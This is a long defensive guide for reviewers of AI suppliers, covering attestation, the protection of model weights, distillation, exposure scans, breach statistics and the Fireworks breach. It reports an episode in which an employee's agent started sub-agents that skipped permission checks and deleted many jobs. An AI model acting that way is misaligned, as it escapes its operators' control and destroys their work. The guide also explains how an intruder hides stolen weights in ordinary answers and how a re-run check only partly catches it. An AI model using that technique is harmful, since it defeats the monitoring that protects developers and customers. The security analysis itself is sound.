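The reviewer should first ask the supplier which components the attestation measures. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists "Intel TDX" as the attestation for Anthropic's closed model but doesn't name the measured software. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, so the measured machine may be only a gateway that forwards prompts elsewhere. In a good answer, the supplier names every program that handles readable text, from the server that receives the prompt to the one that runs the model, and says whether the measurements include the graphics processors and the weights.

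The reviewer should also ask who publishes the expected values and what they are based on. If the supplier publishes a hash but no code, a match shows only that the supplier is running the program it chose. Miller describes a better arrangement: an auditor compares the attested hash with the hash of a program built from public source code, and public logs record what ran each day. If the code has to stay secret, an independent auditor should inspect it and confirm that it matches the hash.

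Finally, the reviewer should find out who can check the attestation reports, and when. If only the supplier checks them, they are little better than a promise from the supplier. The customer's own program should check the reports before sending any data, and send nothing if the check fails. To test this, the customer can ask the supplier to start a machine with slightly altered software, then send it an invented contract to summarize. If a summary comes back, either the check isn't working or the program has switched to an ordinary machine without alerting the customer.

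## Expert ratings of how well model weights are protected

Confidential hardware can hide weights from an operator while a model is running, but suppliers also store weights on disks and move them between machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the supplier. The thief can send it unlimited prompts, train away its safety rules and rehearse attacks on it in private. The developer can't cut off access or install a fix.

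How much a theft of model weights harms a customer depends on whose weights are stolen. Theft of the developer's general model usually harms the customer indirectly. For example, an attacker might use the stolen copy to work out which wording in an email would best hijack the assistant that the customer's staff use.

Theft of a model tuned on the customer's data is more dangerous because the thief can try to extract that data without request limits, filters or logs. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 3,000 attempts of 20 tokens each to extract an account number would cost less than 30 cents.

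### RAND's five levels

RAND's report introduced a widely used scale for how well a company protects its weights. The report focuses on weights because anyone who steals them gets the result of the training without paying for it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND also considered weights easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember.

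| Level | Attackers a company at this level can probably stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
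| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are based on expert judgement rather than tests of real companies. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, 18 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and listed the ways an attacker could steal weights. They then asked the experts how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker. The published scores are rounded averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND describes the kinds of attacker as points on a continuum, so a company that just reaches level 3 may be little safer than one that just misses it.

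The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left out the secrecy of training data, tampering with models and the misuse of legitimate access. A company could therefore reach level 5 and still leak its customers' chat logs or serve a poisoned model.

### How the controls work together

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. An attempted theft by a criminal group shows how the controls work together.

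The group sends an engineer a link to a fake login page. Her hardware security key works only with the real site, so the group can't log in as her. It then tries to install a program on her laptop, but the laptop runs only approved software. Even if the group steals a login token some other way, the systems that hold the weights reject requests from unapproved devices or network locations, and privileged logins expire after an hour. A second employee also has to approve any request for the weights.

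If the group gets that far, cloud rules stop it from writing the weights to storage outside the company's control, and a limit on outgoing traffic slows other ways of taking them out. The company also keeps its sensitive networks separate from the rest and monitors for unusual activity. But the list only describes the design, so a customer can't tell from it how the controls would perform in a real attack.

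RAND also recommends keeping few copies of the weights, because each copy in another cloud adds administrators and disks to guard. Programs should reach the model through a narrow interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer but has no command to read the weights. This is practical because most uses of a model don't require access to the full weights.

These measures are weakest against people who already have access. Two-person approval can stop one dishonest engineer, but not two who work together, and it fails if the second person approves every request without reading it. Companies therefore add insider programmes, which include background checks and monitoring for staff who open or copy things their work doesn't require. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had increased staff vetting and tightened controls on sensitive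 information.

AI agents create a similar problem because they work with an employee's access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second risk report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee set to work on machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake by the agent, but had no monitoring records to confirm it. The company discovered the deletion only because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees.

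### What a traffic limit can do

An ordinary network can impose the same kind of limit on outgoing data as the proposed secure weight module. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, so it takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

That is about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish in one night. If the machines holding the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days. This still allows ordinary text answers, but a very busy service would need a higher limit, and a video-generation service a much higher one.

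The limit only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice it before the 100 days are up. The limit also has to apply to all sites combined. If ten sites each have a copy and their own limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who can reach them all needs only ten days. Compressing the weights to four bits each would halve that time.

A traffic limit gives a customer's fine-tuned weights much less protection. The extra weights from low-rank adaptation might fit in a 200-megabyte file, which a thief could copy in less than half an hour at 10 gigabytes a day. The thief can download the rest if the base model is open-weight, but if it is closed, the file is of little use without the developer's weights. A customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model should therefore focus more on who can open the file than on how fast data can leave.

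### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the machine running the model can also steal weights by hiding them in the model's answers. At many points in an answer, two words would work equally well, such as "begin" and "start", and the model picks one at random. The intruder can make the choice instead, using "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. The answer looks normal, but an accomplice who sent the prompt can read the hidden data.

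In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking answers against a re-run. A separate, trusted machine gets the same prompt and random numbers, runs the same model and works out which token should have come at each point. Rounding causes slight differences even between uncompromised machines, so the check has to tolerate some differences, and the intruder can still hide a little data among them. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check slowed this kind of theft more than 200-fold. If that held for a model with a trillion weights, a theft that would have taken 100 days would take over 50 years.

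The check works only if the intruder can't also control the trusted machine. It also requires another machine to read the customer's prompts, and a supplier that checks answers later has to store the prompts until then. A customer with a zero-retention agreement should ask whether the supplier makes such checks and how long it keeps the prompts for them.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. That level of protection would stop most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a state. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied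 both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact level, because an outsider can't see, for example, whether employees read the requests they approve. It is a weaker reply to the main finding, since Anthropic has said much the same. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers with new methods outside the scope of its protections, and said that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

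The exclusion of insiders could cover even ordinary engineers. In February, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so this exclusion could help explain a rating just below that level.

Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards ASL-3, but the number comes from its own policy and doesn't correspond to level 3 on RAND's scale.

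Anthropic's reports are unusually frank, but they are still self-assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that a trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. The August report lists ten controls, but Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which six. This may hide weaknesses from attackers, but it also keeps customers from knowing which controls to rely on.

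Both companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they have recruited from American intelligence agencies. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that stronger security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models.

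Protecting model weights may also get harder. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects to use more data centres from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities to improve faster than defences. It also thinks that closing other ways to misuse a model will make stealing the weights more attractive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an outside study from 2025 which found that attackers could steal models from today's leading data centres. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that companies might be unable to make dozens of sites secure enough later.

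### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, reported no known theft of model weights as of December 2025. In October 2026, however, intruders broke into Fireworks and took partial weights. The December ratings cover two large developers, so a customer can't use them to judge how well an inference host such as Fireworks protects its weights.

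Weights had also leaked without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. A customer that runs a supplier's model on its own machines can therefore be the source of a leak, and its contract may make it liable.

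A lack of documented thefts from the leading developers doesn't prove that none have happened. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the developer might never find out.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The copier opens ordinary accounts, sends many prompts and trains a model on the replies. No weights leave the developer's machines, so two-person approval doesn't help, and a traffic limit can't distinguish the copier's answers from anyone else's. The imitation may be good at the tasks the copier chose and poor at others.

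SiliconANGLE reports an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train its R1 model, which it released in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. US agencies issued a warning about distillation in September 2026. A customer should keep distillation separate from the theft of weights, because a developer can protect well against one and poorly against the other. News reports sometimes obscure the difference by describing distillation as stealing a model.

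Anthropic's main defence is to give the copier less to learn from. When its Claude Fable 5 model works through a task with outside tools, it writes out reasoning between steps. A smaller model shortens and paraphrases most of this reasoning before the user sees it. To test the defence, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. The rewriting clearly reduced their gains in programming and hacking skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them.

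Some defences against misuse also affect honest customers. A developer can't recognise a long hacking campaign from a single request, so Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. It says retaining data has also helped it catch attackers who used a customer's stolen account or key against that customer. But a hospital or law firm that chose Anthropic for its zero data retention would lose that protection on those models, and should ask which models still offer it.

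Rivals can also use distillation to copy the customer's own model. If a company puts a fine-tuned assistant on its public website, a rival can collect the answers and train a cheaper imitation on them. The company can limit the number of requests from each account and watch for accounts that work through topics systematically, but it can't prevent all copying while the assistant is open to the public.

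### What a rating tells a customer

The December ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, so they can't help a customer choose between the two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level applies to the companies, not to their models. A company may guard its newest model much more closely than one a customer has fine-tuned.

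In Anthropic's February report, for example, the most capable base for its fine-tuned models was then Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not consider powerful enough to need ASL-3 protections. The ten controls belonged to a programme for ASL-3 models, so a customer couldn't assume they covered its own fine-tuned model. Anthropic may have used many of the same controls anyway, but the customer would have had to ask.

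A good rating for weights also doesn't mean that access to the model is secure. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors reached no weights or customer data. RAND's scale doesn't cover this kind of unauthorized use, in which people use a model without stealing its weights.

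The rating is most useful to customers that a foreign state might target. A chain of dental clinics mainly faces criminals, so a supplier near level 3 probably protects weights well enough, and the clinics should spend more time checking how the supplier protects prompts and logs. A defence contractor should assume that neither company can reliably protect weights tuned on the contractor's secrets. It could run an open-weight model on its own isolated machines instead. Or it could leave the secrets out of the training data and supply documents only when someone asks a question, although the supplier's servers would still process them.

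A customer that fine-tunes a model should ask where the supplier keeps the resulting weights, how many copies exist (including backups), who can copy them and when the supplier will delete them. A good answer might be that the supplier keeps two encrypted copies, four named engineers can request access, a second person must approve each request, and the supplier deletes both copies within 30 days of the contract's end. "We follow RAND level 3" is a poor answer unless the supplier can say who made the assessment, when, and which systems the assessor could inspect.

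The supplier can produce better evidence by testing its own controls. It can place a dummy file of the same size beside the customer's fine-tuned weights, hire outside testers to try to steal the dummy, and tell the customer how far they got and how long its staff took to notice.

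## Internet scans and surveys of AI suppliers

Expert ratings of weight security cover only a few large developers. A customer considering a ten-person start-up may learn more from an internet scan, which checks thousands of companies in the same way without their help. Surveys and breach datasets also cover many companies, but they depend on what organisations report after something has gone wrong. Most publishers of these scans, surveys and datasets sell a product or service that their findings make more attractive.

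### How an outside scan infers a flaw

Black Kite (2026), which sells security ratings of suppliers, published a report on the AI supply chain on 10 November 2026. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company scanned 18,160 AI suppliers and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, about 6,200. Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount had ten or fewer employees.

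A scan of this kind starts with a list of the supplier's internet addresses. The scanner connects to each one, and many machines reply with a banner, a short greeting that names their software and its version. The scanner then looks up that version in a public list of known flaws. It doesn't test whether an attacker could use the flaw.

This can go wrong even when the version number is right. Suppose a supplier's web server shows its version as Apache 2.4.52. The scanner flags the server because the Apache project fixed a critical flaw in version 2.4.53. But Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, adds security fixes to its copy of Apache without changing the main version number, a practice called backporting, so a server running Ubuntu may have had the fix for years. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, told Hinton that the company reads more detailed build numbers where it can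 see them, but that a finding is still "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

Other flaws matter only if the supplier has switched on a particular feature. Rapid Reset, for example, lets an attacker overload a web server that uses the HTTP/2 protocol. Black Kite matched this flaw to 2,902 companies by software version and then tested for HTTP/2. It couldn't check 880 of them because they sat behind content delivery networks, which answer web requests on a company's behalf. Of the other 2,022, fewer than half (963) had HTTP/2 switched on and were therefore exposed.

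Black Kite counted only the 963, but Dikbiyik described no similar test for the other flaws. Halving the 34.2% would not correct it, because some flaws don't depend on an optional feature and others depend on a rare one.

Black Kite also found that 9.8% of the suppliers had a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Without Rapid Reset, the share falls to 5.5%. The lower figure is more useful to a customer worried about confidentiality, because Rapid Reset can take a service offline but doesn't expose data.

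The scan doesn't show that AI suppliers are worse than other companies. Black Kite had earlier matched Rapid Reset to over 72,000 of the 250,000 companies of all kinds it monitors, about 29%. Before the extra test, the share among AI suppliers was 16%. The AI suppliers may look better only because they are small and have fewer machines to flag.

Size matters even more for stolen logins. Black Kite searched recent records from infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. It found employee logins from 1.7% of the suppliers with ten or fewer employees and from 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000. If the average small supplier has five employees, each employee has about a 0.34% chance of appearing in the records. At the same rate per person, the chance of finding at least one login from a company of 500 would be:

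1 − (1 − 0.0034)^500 ≈ 82%

The larger suppliers may therefore be doing better per employee than the tiny ones. Dikbiyik accepts that bigger companies have more computers to infect, but he hasn't calculated rates per employee. A stolen login may also no longer work, so he calls it "a question to put to the supplier, not proof of a breach".

A customer whose rating service flags a supplier should ask the service how it identified the flaw. Black Kite, for example, gives a match "very high" confidence if it has direct evidence that the supplier runs a vulnerable version. It gives "high" confidence if the supplier runs the product and most installed copies are vulnerable, so a supplier that has already updated could still be flagged. The customer should then ask the supplier which exact package version it runs, when the flaw was fixed and whether the machine handles customer data.

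A supplier with no flags may still be insecure, because an outside scan can't show who reads the prompts, how long the supplier keeps them or whether its tenant isolation works.

Scans from inside a company's cloud account can find more. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the security company Orca found at least one known vulnerability at 81.2% of companies running AI packages. This is consistent with Black Kite's 34.2%, because Orca counted vulnerabilities of any severity and studied companies that use AI, not just those that sell it. Companies had not yet dealt with 99.9% of the alerts that had an available fix. If Orca counted only open alerts, this figure would be close to 100% however quickly companies fixed flaws, because a fixed flaw would drop off the list.

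### Servers that answer without a login

Testing whether a server carries out a request gives stronger evidence than reading its version number. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* (Marr) describes such a test by Intruder, which sells external scanning. The Hacker News (2026) published a shorter version, labelled as a partner contribution.

Intruder searched public records of website certificates for names beginning with "ai" or "llm" and for names associated with popular AI programs. This search found about 2 million hosts with a million exposed services. The sample probably leaves out AI servers with unrelated names.

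One program the researchers looked for was Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the owner's machine. If an Ollama server listed a model, they sent it the word "Hello" without logging in, and 31% of the servers answered. They also counted open copies of three other programs.

| Program | Use | Found on the internet | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
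| Langflow | Building AI workflows | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Building AI agents | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The 31% is by far the worst of the four results. Default settings probably explain much of the difference, since Open WebUI normally requires an account and Ollama doesn't. Some of the Ollama servers that didn't answer may have been switched off or short of memory, rather than protected by a login.

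Ollama doesn't store messages, so a stranger who finds an open server can use its model but can't read earlier conversations. Open copies of Flowise are rarer but more dangerous, because a visitor could change a company's chatbot or use the tools connected to it to take data from other systems.

The 31% is not directly comparable with the 18% in an earlier scan by the network company Cisco, although Marr compares them and concludes that the problem is growing. For Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 1,139 Ollama servers, of which 214 answered a test prompt. Most of the others were also reachable without a login but had no model to answer with. Intruder sent its prompt only to servers that listed a model, which would raise the percentage even if nothing had changed.

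Many of these servers probably don't belong to suppliers, so the 31% is not the share of AI suppliers that leave their models open. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan that found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, more than a third of which appeared only once. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections. The networks of up to 19% couldn't be classified.

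Results also depend on what researchers accept as a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server refuse a visitor before it shows anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many sites instead load a normal page with a login form. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) used a stricter rule and confirmed an exposed model server only with evidence from both the program and the model.

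A customer shouldn't probe a supplier's machines without permission, but it can ask the supplier to run the same test. A good answer lists every AI service the supplier has on the internet and shows that each one refused a request made without a login.

### Chat logs open to anyone

Outsiders have also found customer data that anyone could read. In January 2025, Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of Wiz's warning. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the database was so easy to find that other people had probably found it too. It is not publicly known whether anyone copied the data.

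In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, which gives customers access to models from several developers. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some of the logs contained home addresses and dates of birth. Others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so the bucket may have exposed the conversations of people who had never heard of 302.ai.

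The bucket went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had taken the files, but outsiders normally can't see who else has opened a storage bucket. Only the owner's access logs could show that, so a customer should ask whether the supplier logs every read of stored chats and how long it keeps those logs.

The two cases show that such mistakes happen at AI companies, but not how often. Researchers publish the open databases they find but seldom say how many closed ones they tried.

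### IBM's figures on missing access controls

The best-known survey figure on this subject comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Only 13% of these organisations, or about 78, reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications, so the 97% represents about 76 organisations.

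IBM wrote in its summary that 97% of AI-related breaches "involved AI systems that lacked proper access controls", but in its key findings the 97% is a share of organisations. That share could include an organisation that had proper controls on the breached system but not on another. Respondents also judged their own controls after a breach, when they may have been more likely to call them inadequate.

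IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Among the most common causes were compromised connections and add-ons and badly configured cloud services, which each accounted for 27%.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* gives the exact share as 21% and adds that 92% of those organisations lacked proper AI access controls, such as permissions based on a person's role. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, also reports the 92% figure and notes that using open-source or proprietary models made almost no difference.

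The fall from 97% to 92% doesn't show that companies improved, because Ponemon studies a different group each year. Ponemon doesn't choose the group at random and thinks its selection favours organisations with well-developed security programmes. The findings also support the use of identity and encryption products, which IBM sells.

Neither percentage can show that missing controls caused the breaches, because Ponemon studied only organisations that had been through a breach. Researchers would also need the bottom row of this table, which uses the 2025 figures:

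| | Lacked AI access controls | Had AI access controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | About 76 | About 2 |
| Similar organisations with no breach | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose researchers surveyed 1,000 similar organisations that used AI and had no breach. If 970 of them also lacked access controls, there would be no sign that the controls made a difference. If only 500 lacked them, missing controls would be associated with a much higher risk of a breach. That still wouldn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, since a company that neglects access controls may also neglect updates and staff training. The researchers would get better evidence by recording each company's controls first and then waiting to see which companies had breaches.

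The 2026 edition allows a partial comparison between breached organisations with and without an AI-related breach. Emerging Europe reports that 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. If IBM used the same definition for both figures, about 245 of the 476 organisations without an AI-related breach lacked the controls, or roughly half, compared with 92% of those with one. This is some evidence that the controls help, though every organisation in the comparison had suffered a breach of some kind.

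These surveys ask organisations about their own AI systems, so they don't measure how well AI suppliers protect their customers. They are more useful as a reason for customers to check their own settings, such as who can use the assistant and which systems it can reach.

### How many breaches come through suppliers

Estimates of how often suppliers are involved in breaches differ partly because they measure different things. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* drew on cases from its own investigators and many other organisations. It found a third party involved in 30% of 12,195 confirmed breaches, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's definition of third-party involvement includes attacks through flaws in another company's software, even if that company never held the victim's data.

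Kroll, which helps companies respond to breaches, counts affected people instead. *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they’ve never heard* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten people affected by the breaches Kroll handled had their data exposed through an outside supplier. One large breach can dominate a figure like this. If nine companies each lose 1,000 people's records and one supplier loses 21,000, the supplier accounts for 70% of the people but 10% of the breaches. Technology companies accounted for 6% of Kroll's cases and 60% of the people affected.

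Kroll's figure also covers only its own clients, and Pogorelec doesn't give the number of cases. Separately, around four in ten respondents said dependence on suppliers made it harder to decide how to respond to a breach, but this finding is about opinions.

Black Kite's *Third Party Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 136 supplier breaches from 2025, with an average of 5.28 publicly named victims each. The report includes only disclosed breaches, so the real number of victims is probably higher.

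None of these three datasets gives a separate rate for AI suppliers, so a customer can't use them to estimate the chance that a particular supplier will lose its data. A clean public record is weak evidence that a supplier has had no incidents, because in Black Kite's data companies detected the attacks in a median of 10 days, but the public waited an average of 117 days to hear about them. The customer should ask the supplier whether it is investigating any unannounced incidents.

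## Incident reports: how customer data was lost through AI suppliers

Breach statistics seldom show how intruders got in or why they could reach so much. The notices that companies publish after an incident are more informative, although each company mainly describes its own part. The October 2026 breach at Fireworks, the inference host, is especially useful to a reviewer because three Fireworks customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) have given separate accounts, and they had not all entrusted it with the same thing.

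### What the intruders took from Fireworks

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had used them to read environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). An environment variable is a setting that a program reads as it runs, and programmers often use one to give the program a key. An evaluation job tests a model on a set of examples, and it may need a key to fetch those examples from the customer's storage. The intruder therefore obtained keys to systems that Fireworks didn't run.

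In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. By 9 November, its investigators had found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists invoices, account balances and usage records among the billing data, along with the names and descriptions that customers had given their files and models. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers.

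"Incomplete" could mean that the file was missing half of the model's layers, which would make it of little use to a thief. It could also mean that the copy was saved halfway through training, in which case it may run well and may already have memorised some of the customer's text. A customer with a fine-tuned model at Fireworks should ask which kind the intruder took.

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used the incident to reach those machines and run a program there. Fireworks noticed the same day, according to 杨, and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said this breach involved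 tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses stolen credentials to reach Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder reached personal information |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
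| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders took a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its wider findings; Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber notifies state authorities |

Fireworks hasn't disclosed how the first intruder got the company's internal credentials, so its other customers can't check whether they have the same weakness. It blames the first intrusion on a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. It hasn't said who carried out the second intrusion.

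David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The date of Uber's loss fits the first intrusion, but Cursor gives no date for the theft of its key, and Notion doesn't link its loss to either intrusion. More than one thief may also have been involved. Greig reports Google's finding that some of these groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others, who sell it.

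### Uber: valid credentials and no alarm

Uber had created a cloud storage area for its supplier's work, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). An intruder entered it with credentials stolen from the supplier and took images of driver's licences showing names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. Uber says the credentials didn't give access to any of its other systems, so keeping this storage separate limited the damage.

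Reports differ on where the images were. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report on the notice Uber filed in California, reports that the intruder entered Uber's account with the supplier. CyberSec24 describes storage that belonged to Uber, and Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* adds that Uber's own cloud security team managed it. If that's right, Uber could have decided how many images to store, how long to keep them and which machines could read them. A review of how long Fireworks keeps data would then have missed the problem, because the images were in Uber's storage.

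The intruder reached Uber's data a day after Fireworks first noticed the misuse and two days before Fireworks told Uber. Fireworks may not have known on 6 October that Uber was at risk. But if it had immediately warned every customer whose keys it held, Uber might have cut the connection in time. A customer can require in its contract that the supplier notify it when the supplier suspects that someone has stolen credentials, even before the supplier knows whose data the thief opened.

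*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) gave an early count of 7,870 people, based on filings in three states. The total turned out to be 149,346, about 19 times as many. Uber has found no misuse of the data and is offering free credit monitoring, but the people affected can't change their dates of birth.

Stan also notes that it's unclear why an inference host had driver's licence data at all. A reviewer at Uber could have asked this before anyone signed a contract, and might have learned that the supplier needed far fewer images or none.

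### Cursor: from one key to a tampered extension

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker copied data from one of the company's storage buckets after getting the key from Fireworks, to whom Cursor had given it. The bucket held traces, which are step-by-step records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. The traces came mostly from 2025 and from users who had not switched on privacy mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

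The key could only read files, so the attacker couldn't alter the traces. But a few traces contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These credentials let the attacker into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. The tools held old source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and passwords or keys that users had sent to the support team.

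One of the stolen credentials gave the attacker access to the cache from which Cursor served extensions (add-on programs) to its users. On 29 October, the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. Anyone who checked only the extensions' original source, which was clean, would have missed the tampering. Checking the served file against the publisher's hash or signature could have caught it.

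According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered copy of the extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to open a lasting connection through which the attacker could log in. The login would have failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights, but it still left behind programs that kept running after the user removed it. At most 5,000 users received the tampered copy.

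Cursor reports that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed in the traces. However, the attacker needed only a few working credentials to reach Cursor's internal tools and then other people's computers. The reviewer should ask what the exposed credentials gave access to as well as how many there were.

Cursor acknowledged its own part in the incident rather than attributing it only to Fireworks, saying that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It noticed the activity through its own monitoring, but hasn't said how long the attacker had been reading the bucket by then. The last activity it saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked.

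### Notion: chat transcripts at the host

Fireworks ran open-weight models inside Notion's product and sorted chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The intruders took chat transcripts belonging to Insights, which according to Stan came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Notion says that most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or the workspace, and that none contained the results of tools the assistant had used. This makes them less useful to a thief, but the words in a chat can still identify people, as in a transcript that begins "Rewrite this warning letter to our Leeds warehouse manager". Notion sensibly told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any password or key that someone had pasted into a chat.

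Notion learned the scale of the problem in stages. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told it about a small set of affected data, which turned out to be invented test data. Notion had disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customers' data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had reached. Deleting the data prevented another theft from Fireworks' machines but didn't remove any copies the intruders already had.

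### Why zero data retention didn't protect this data

杨 reports that zero data retention was the default for Fireworks' inference service and two of its other products, and that Fireworks has found no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs there. Fireworks may well have followed this policy, but the intruders found customer data in places it didn't cover.

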